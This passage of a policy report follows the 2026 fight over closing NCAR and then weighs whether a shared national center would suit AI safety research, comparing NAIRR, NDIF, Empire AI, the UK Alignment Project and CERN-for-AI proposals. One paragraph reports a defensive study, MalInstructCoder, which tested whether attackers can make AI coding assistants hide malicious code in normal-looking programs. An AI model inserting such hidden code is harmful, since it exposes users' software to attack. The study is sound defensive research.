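On 20 August the Environmental Defense Fund sued to stop the closure of the center, which it called politically motivated. The suit went further than the injunction, which protected only the supercomputing facility. The group mainly argued that the administration lacked the authority to close the center, according to Clark (2026) in *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*. It also joined the Union of Concerned Scientists in a separate suit for government records about the plan, as the Union announced in *National Science Foundation and White House Sued*.

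In September, the June injunction was still the latest entry in the Climate Litigation Database's *University Corporation for Atmospheric Research v. National Science Foundation*. UCAR was still managing the center for NSF on 21 October, when Merket (2026), in *UCAR and NSF NCAR researchers honored by AMS and AGU*, quoted UCAR's interim president, Eric Barron. The center therefore seems to have entered December under UCAR, with the Wyoming facility protected for now and the future of its other parts unsettled.

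Its leadership had changed, however. Joseph's last day as director was 13 November, according to an online petition, *Demand Transparency from UCAR on the Dismissal of NCAR Director* (2026). The petition calls his departure a dismissal and asks UCAR to explain it, given that his contract ran until 2029. It is one-sided and offers no evidence that NSF was involved.

### Which founding choices exposed or protected the center

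The 1964 policy left the center exposed because one agency's decision could threaten all of it. But several federal sponsors might not have protected it much better in 2025, because the plan came from the White House budget office, which also oversees the other agencies' budgets. More federal sponsors would have helped if a single agency had lost interest, as the Air Force nearly did in 1957, but much less against a whole administration.

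Money from outside the federal government would have made the center more independent, but the center had never found much. Private donors had paid for a building and a few fellowships, while the supercomputing facility alone cost UCAR almost $30 million a year. Partners could also become rivals, as the University of Wyoming did when it became NSF's first choice to take over the facility it had helped create.

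Because the federal government owned the mesa, NSF could look for new owners, although Colorado's reverter clause limited what they could do there. Owning the mesa, as UCAR's trustees had wanted, might not have protected UCAR. It owned the Wyoming facility, but the agreements let NSF order its transfer. Owning the facility still helped a little in court, where the judge counted the threat to UCAR's property among the harms that justified an injunction.

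The founders protected NCAR best by creating a separate corporation, UCAR, to run it. UCAR had its own employees, an agreement with NSF and contracts with other organizations, so it could show a judge that NSF's order had changed its obligations and was harming it. A laboratory inside NSF could hardly have sued the agency's leaders. But the same arrangement also let NSF replace UCAR with another operator without closing the facility.

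The member universities gave the center many defenders, but they could not prevent the decision. Wisconsin's letter to NSF supporting the center was dated 20 February, eight days after NSF announced it would transfer the supercomputer. In March CU Boulder's *University statement on the preservation of NCAR* (2026) urged NSF to keep the center whole. Comments like these were most useful in court, where NSF's failure to consider them became one of the two grounds for the injunction.

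Putting the center in Boulder, where Roberts had wanted to live, may also have made it vulnerable if the administration was partly punishing Colorado. But the location also gave it defenders in Congress. According to UCAR's *Support received for NSF NCAR and other updates*, two Colorado representatives, the Democrat Joe Neguse and the Republican Jeff Hurd, led a letter calling for continued funding, and senators tried to protect the center in the 2026 spending bill.

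## Would a shared national center suit AI safety research?

AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, how to detect when they don't, and how to limit the harm. Some researchers develop training methods or test systems for dangerous abilities. Others work on interpretability, which means examining a system's internal calculations to learn why it behaves as it does. Many people use the phrase "AI safety" more broadly, and according to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026), it means at least four different things to different groups, who misunderstand each other at summits and in legislation. A center would have to choose a definition before deciding whose projects to accept.

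The heads of university departments planned NCAR, and universities employed about half of the country's atmospheric scientists with doctorates. By contrast, *Building Big Science from the Bottom Up*, an essay on the future of AI safety, divides the field's technical researchers among large AI companies, smaller safety organizations and people working independently. Some professors work on AI safety too, but a university consortium like UCAR would leave out many of the field's leading researchers.

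### What outside researchers lack

Researchers who do not work for a leading AI company are short of computing power, access to the strongest models, engineers and stable funding.

An AI model consists largely of a huge set of numbers, called weights, which its developer adjusts during training. To study how the model works, a scientist has to run it and record or change the intermediate steps of its calculation, which requires the weights and enough specialized chips to hold them. Companies usually sell access to their strongest models through an interface that returns answers but not the weights, and they have not released some models at all. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but the leading companies' best models are not open.

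Large experiments also need engineers who can keep many chips working together. Companies pay these engineers far more than universities do, and short grants are poorly suited to funding permanent jobs. Meteorologists made much the same complaint about their military contracts in 1958.

### Shared resources in late 2026

The broadest American program is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). NSF uses it to give researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models that other organizations provide. NSF launched it in January 2024 with partners such as NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft. It was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent, according to Government Executive (2026).

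NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years for an operations center to run the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that the program's pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in two and a half years. The pilot supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private partners, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

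The award is $7 million a year, less than a quarter of what UCAR spends on its Wyoming supercomputing center. It pays for a national website, training, user support and coordination, while the partners supply the computers. The operations center is therefore more like the small coordinating office that the National Science Board wanted in 1959 than like NCAR.

Safety is only part of NAIRR's purpose. It aims to make AI more interpretable, secure and trustworthy, but also to speed up discovery and expand the AI workforce. The National Science Foundation's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one safety project at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. Researchers there built a tool, MalInstructCoder, to test whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants hide malicious code in programs that looked normal. The risk they found came from attacks on the assistant rather than on the software it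 wrote.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) at Northeastern University is much closer to a shared instrument for safety research. In the project description reprinted in HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, NSF explains that the project is needed because developers train large AI systems automatically on data instead of writing them line by line, so people cannot tell how they work by reading the program. According to the grant-listing site Granted AI, NSF provided $9 million, and US researchers can use the facility for free.

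The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open models running on Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Scientists anywhere in the country can inspect a model's internal calculations and change them to see what happens, without hosting a copy. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, as NDIF's largest language model. Users can request other models, including checkpoints (copies a developer saved during training), but NDIF can host only what developers have published.

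Empire AI, a consortium of ten universities and research institutions in New York, is the closest equivalent to UCAR. Its members share a computing center at the University at Buffalo. The consortium's public and private backers have committed over $500 million, and as much as $340 million of that is capital money from the state, according to the Central New York Business Journal. Its first machine, Alpha, started in 2024 and supported more than 130 projects. The second, Beta, cost $40 million and has eleven times Alpha's capacity for training AI models, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). The governor's office called Beta the most powerful academic research computer in the country.

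When Beta opened in August 2026, more than 300 projects were already waiting to use it. This is good evidence that professors want more computing power, but most of the fields the consortium mentions, such as health care, climate science and manufacturing, have little to do with AI safety. The machine serves researchers in New York, so it offers the rest of the country less than UCAR promised nonmember universities.

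Britain has relied more on grants. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers could also receive computing credits and advice from the institute's staff. Canadian and Australian agencies, charities and several AI companies helped pay for it. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, or a fifth of the total, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026).

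The fund's short history illustrates the problem of stability. In March, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reported that a second round would open in the summer. The institute has since closed applications and considers a similar program unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A professor who had planned to hire an engineer with second-round money would have had to find other funding.

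### Proposals for something larger

Many people want a larger institution, and their favorite model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that its member countries fund together. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. People use the phrase for three different projects: training the most advanced models, applying AI to socially useful purposes, and doing basic research, which may include research on safety.

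The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a European laboratory for trustworthy AI, on the grounds that the European Union cannot depend on foreign companies or on regulation alone. The think tank also wants the laboratory to compete with those companies. Its *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that competing by 2026 would probably have required about 200,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 superchips at no more than five sites.

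Holger Hoos, a professor of AI at RWTH Aachen, and his colleague Morten Irgens also want one European center. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they argue that Europe needs more than computers in many places. Much like NCAR's planners, they want to bring talent and equipment together in one institution with a long-term public commitment.

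Other proposals draw on different precedents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* calls on the US government to build AI models far more powerful than private companies can currently justify paying for, so that researchers can learn about their dangers years in advance. The Technology Policy Institute prefers the example of RAND, the research corporation that helped develop American nuclear strategy, and wants an independent institution to work out the basic ideas of AI governance, a task that would need good analysts more than large computers.

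No published proposal for an AI safety center appears to cite NCAR. This is a little surprising, because NCAR's founders dealt directly with how to share expensive equipment among universities without weakening them. CERN is much better known, however, and its joint ownership by many governments suits people who want international control of AI.

### The Blue Book's reasons applied to AI

The Blue Book's four reasons for an institute were the scale of the problem, the need for equipment, the need for several disciplines, and the alliance of research with teaching. These reasons concerned atmospheric research, but one can ask whether each also applies to AI safety research.

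AI safety warrants large-scale research because companies sell the same systems all over the world, so one failure can affect people in many countries. But that research need not happen in one place. Griffin reports that the British fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and supported about one in thirteen. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but if even one in ten deserved money, the fund could have more than doubled the number of projects it supported without building anything.

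In 1958, meteorology departments could not attract enough qualified students to fill their assistantships, so the field's planners had some reason to think a new institute would attract people whom grants had not. AI safety already has the applicants, so scale is a reason to prefer grants.

Equipment was the planners' best reason for an institute, and it is also the best reason for a shared AI center. A department with a few chips cannot run the largest open models, and each university that built its own cluster would need its own engineers. Empire AI's members evidently found sharing worthwhile. But the University Committee on Atmospheric Research also had a reason to put its equipment in one place, because scientists often had to use planes, radar and computers together.

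AI researchers rarely have to be near their equipment. NDIF's users work over the internet on a computer in Illinois and may never meet its engineers. A shared computing service could serve such researchers without a permanent research staff or even its own building. The Blue Book left single-engine planes out of its fleet because universities could rent them locally. By the same reasoning, an AI center should not buy equipment for experiments on small models, since researchers can rent computing time from commercial providers.

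Access to the strongest models is a more serious difficulty. NCAR could buy a Convair and borrow a jet from the Air Force, but a public center can't buy model weights that a company refuses to sell. If the company lends access instead, it can set conditions or withdraw that access. NCAR's planners wanted to avoid this kind of dependence and thought it imperative that the aircraft be "under the complete control of the scientists" and available whenever and wherever a problem required them. Without the companies' cooperation, an AI center would have such control only over open models and models it trained itself.

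AI safety also needs several disciplines. The British grants funded work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, so a funder can support all these fields without employing anyone from them. However, separate grants do not make an economist and a computer scientist work on the same problem. Larger joint grants might, and they might also have brought chemists and cloud physicists together in 1958.

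A center would do more to solve the shortage of engineers. The Blue Book planned for almost two technical and professional employees for each scientist. Grants of up to £1 million can pay for an engineer or two, but not for a group that maintains software for everyone and stays when a project ends. The planners wrote that scientists, without such a group, had "created and destroyed" several fine flying laboratories in the "hit and run" research of earlier years.

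There is also some evidence that a public institution can hire such people despite the companies' higher pay. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That is about as many as the whole scientific staff proposed in the Blue Book. But the institute gives its staff substantial computing resources and priority access to top models, which a university center might not be able to provide.

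The fourth reason, keeping research and teaching together without unbalancing universities, is much weaker for AI. A fleet of aircraft might have dominated a meteorology department, but students can use a distant computer without changing their department. The center might instead draw professors away from their students. NCAR's history does not show how large that effect would be, because there is no good count of the staff that departments lost to NCAR.

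Companies are probably a greater threat to university teaching in AI than a public center would be. A center could help by giving researchers who might otherwise join a company a reason to stay near universities, such as a joint appointment. The Blue Book also said that graduate students would do thesis research at the institute when they needed its equipment. An AI center could likewise host students who have to work with its engineers, while most others used its computers remotely.

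### The cost in 2026 dollars

In February 1959 the universities estimated that their institute would cost $71.3 million over six years. Converting this sum to October 2026 dollars means multiplying it by 11.68, because the consumer price index rose from 28.9 in February 1959 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Historical Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)*, 2021) to 337.511 in October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer Price Index*, 2026).

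| Item in the 1959 plan | Original estimate | October 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Whole institute, six years | $71.3 million | $833 million |
| Operating the nine aircraft for one year | $4.4 million | $51 million |
| Operating the institute in its sixth year | $13.3 million | $155 million |
| Operating the computer for one year | $1.1 million | $13 million |

Consumer prices are only a rough guide, because computing has become far cheaper since 1959 and scientists' pay has risen faster than prices. But the conversion gives a fair idea of how much the universities were asking the government to spend.

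The converted budget of $833 million would buy about twenty academic AI clusters like Empire AI's Beta, at $40 million each. One Beta costs about as much as three years of the computer planned in the Blue Book. Empire AI's backers have committed an amount equal to three-fifths of the converted budget, so a few universities and one large state could fund an institution of the size planned for NCAR.

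The comparison changes if the center has to match the leading companies. Spending all $833 million on the 200,000 superchips in the European proposal would allow less than $4,200 for each and leave nothing for buildings, electricity or staff. At $30,000 each, which is probably too low, the chips alone would cost $6 billion, about seven times the Blue Book's entire budget.

Computers would also take a much larger share of an AI center's money. The 1959 plan allotted about 8 percent of the institute's sixth-year spending to operating the computer. NCAR's first very large computer ran for more than ten years. Empire AI moved from Alpha to a machine with eleven times the training capacity in about two years, and it expects to complete a permanent facility, Gamma, by the end of 2027. A six-year budget for an AI center would therefore have to cover at least one replacement of its main equipment,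 or its permanent staff would soon be left with an obsolete computer.

### Speed and secrecy

NCAR's planners allowed six years to reach full operation because they could not find good scientists any faster. They warned that buying equipment too quickly might pressure the institute to hire weaker staff. They also expected progress in understanding the atmosphere to take decades. Unlike the atmosphere, AI models are replaced by new ones, so an AI center that took six years to build might open with plans for studying models that nobody used any more.

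Empire AI shows that a consortium can obtain equipment quickly: New York's governor announced the project in 2024, and its first machine started the same year. Choosing a research program that will remain useful is harder. The European proposal for 200,000 superchips was meant to match the AI companies by 2026, and that year is almost over. A center could reduce the risk of its research becoming outdated by starting in rented space with existing models, as NCAR started in borrowed rooms, and by studying methods that apply to many models instead of the faults of a single one.

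Some findings would also be dangerous to publish. Meteorologists can share measurements from inside a thunderstorm with everyone, but a published method for making a coding assistant insert malicious code may help criminals as well as the developers trying to fix the weakness. For open models, an AI center could match the Blue Book's promise of equal access, but it would have to vet users more carefully before letting them work on a company's unreleased systems or on methods of attack.

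A shared center could separate its open and restricted work, with different computers and publication rules for each. Physicists and biologists already work under such restrictions in some laboratories. But scientists from small universities may find it hard to get permission to do restricted work, and outsiders cannot check results they are not allowed to see. If AI companies decided what was too dangerous to publish, they could also suppress findings that were merely embarrassing.

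### Would companies cooperate?

Supporters of a shared laboratory have some reason to hope that companies would cooperate. In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in building larger models if every other leading company in the world agreed to one. He answered "I think so," and said he had long hoped that companies would "collaborate, you know, in a scientific way" as they approached AI with general human abilities. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post, quotes the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter.

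Companies already contribute to public programs. OpenAI and Microsoft are partners in NAIRR, and both of them, along with Anthropic, support the British grants. But giving money or computing credits is much easier than giving outsiders the weights of an unreleased model, which a competitor might steal. Hassabis's answer also depended on all the other companies agreeing, so we can't infer from it what Google DeepMind would share on its own.

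Brundage supports a CERN for AI but takes this problem seriously in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He once thought the idea had made little progress because of conflicting interests. He later decided that the main obstacle was the lack of a detailed plan that addressed people's doubts, especially about how the laboratory would fit the incentives of companies and countries. If he is right, supporters need something like the Blue Book, with a budget, a research program and rules for access. Unlike the Blue Book, the plan would also need to include an agreement with the companies that own the models.

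The government could avoid the need for such an agreement by training powerful models itself, as the Foundation for American Innovation proposes. Scientists would then control their main instrument, but the cost would be closer to a company's budget than to NCAR's.

### Alternatives to one center

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that a research laboratory would address the wrong problem, because the main obstacles to AI safety are enforcement and political will, not a shortage of research. It says the versions of a CERN for AI that would help most, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, are probably unrealistic. It recommends an international treaty limiting AI, followed by an organization like the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify that countries comply.

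This is a good objection to a laboratory offered as a substitute for rules. It is less convincing as a reason to do no shared research, since inspectors need reliable ways to test AI systems. Brundage mentions the problem of how skeptical outsiders can verify that a system is safe without compromising its developer's security. Researchers could work on that problem at a center, at universities or inside the verification body. Chatham House has noted that no single global institution promotes or researches safer AI, but countries could agree on common rules and still leave the research to national institutes.

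Grants are the simplest alternative for people who already have ideas and enough equipment. A funder can award them quickly, support several competing approaches and stop funding those that fail. Three-year or five-year grants would also let professors hire engineers on better terms. But grants would not give anyone access to a model that a company keeps private, and a fund that depends on AI companies for money may be reluctant to support research that could harm those companies.

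The government could instead require companies to give qualified outside researchers access to their strongest models, which a new computing center could not provide. A company could keep the weights on its own machines and let researchers run approved experiments remotely, much as NDIF does with open models. A public agency would have to choose the researchers, because otherwise the company would decide who could study its models. The agency would also have to pay for computing time and protect researchers from a company that disliked their results.

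Requiring companies to give outside researchers access to their models also has weaknesses. A company could watch the experiments and correct only the faults the researchers were looking for. It might also know much more about the model than they did, and if its interface hid important internal calculations, they could run only the tests it allowed. Researchers would therefore still need their own engineers. A small center that managed access for many universities could employ these engineers and negotiate with the companies without owning a large computer.

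Several smaller centers might suit AI safety research better than one large one. *Building Big Science from the Bottom Up* grants that AI safety lacks the central infrastructure of a field like particle physics, but argues for building large projects from the bottom up. NSF's new State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs program will help regions share computers. Binghamton University is setting up a Center for AI Responsibility and Research with a $30 million gift and $25 million from SUNY, the state university system. Smaller centers could try different methods and would not all lose their funding at once.

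This last advantage matters because NAIRR and NDIF both depend on NSF, as NCAR does. Empire AI's state and private money would give its researchers some protection from a decision in Washington like the plan to break up NCAR. But small centers would also compete for the same few engineers, and perhaps none would have enough influence to get access to a company's best model.

### Would a safety center speed up AI itself?

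A center that made AI safer might also help companies make it more powerful. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers. Scientists who learn how a model carries out a calculation may find a way to improve the model. The British fund offers to introduce researchers to investors who want to develop commercial products from their research. Better safety products may be valuable, but they can also help companies sell more capable systems.

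The danger would be greatest at a center that trained its own leading models. The Foundation for American Innovation openly accepts this because it wants scientists to study dangerous abilities before companies can afford to build them. But the project would create those abilities sooner, and others might steal or copy the results. The Centre for Future Generations wants a European laboratory that can compete with private companies. That would add another competitor to the race, even if the laboratory took safety seriously.

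A center that studied only existing open models would add much less to the pace of AI development. Companies already have far more computing power than a machine like Beta, so a few hundred academic projects would be unlikely to change that pace much. Individual discoveries could still matter, since a cheap improvement in training would help everyone who used it.

Rules could reduce this risk but might not last. A center could refuse projects whose main purpose was to improve performance, and ask reviewers to consider how others might use the results. Such a limit would be harder to keep once staff, users and funders wanted the center to do more. The Blue Book confined NCAR to basic research, yet within ten years of NCAR's opening, NSF had asked it to manage a hail suppression experiment. NAIRR has had broader aims from the start, and its leaders have linked the new operations center to the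 White House's Genesis Mission, which is meant to speed up scientific discovery with AI. A safety center that relied on the same program for computers would have to compete for them with projects designed to make AI more capable.
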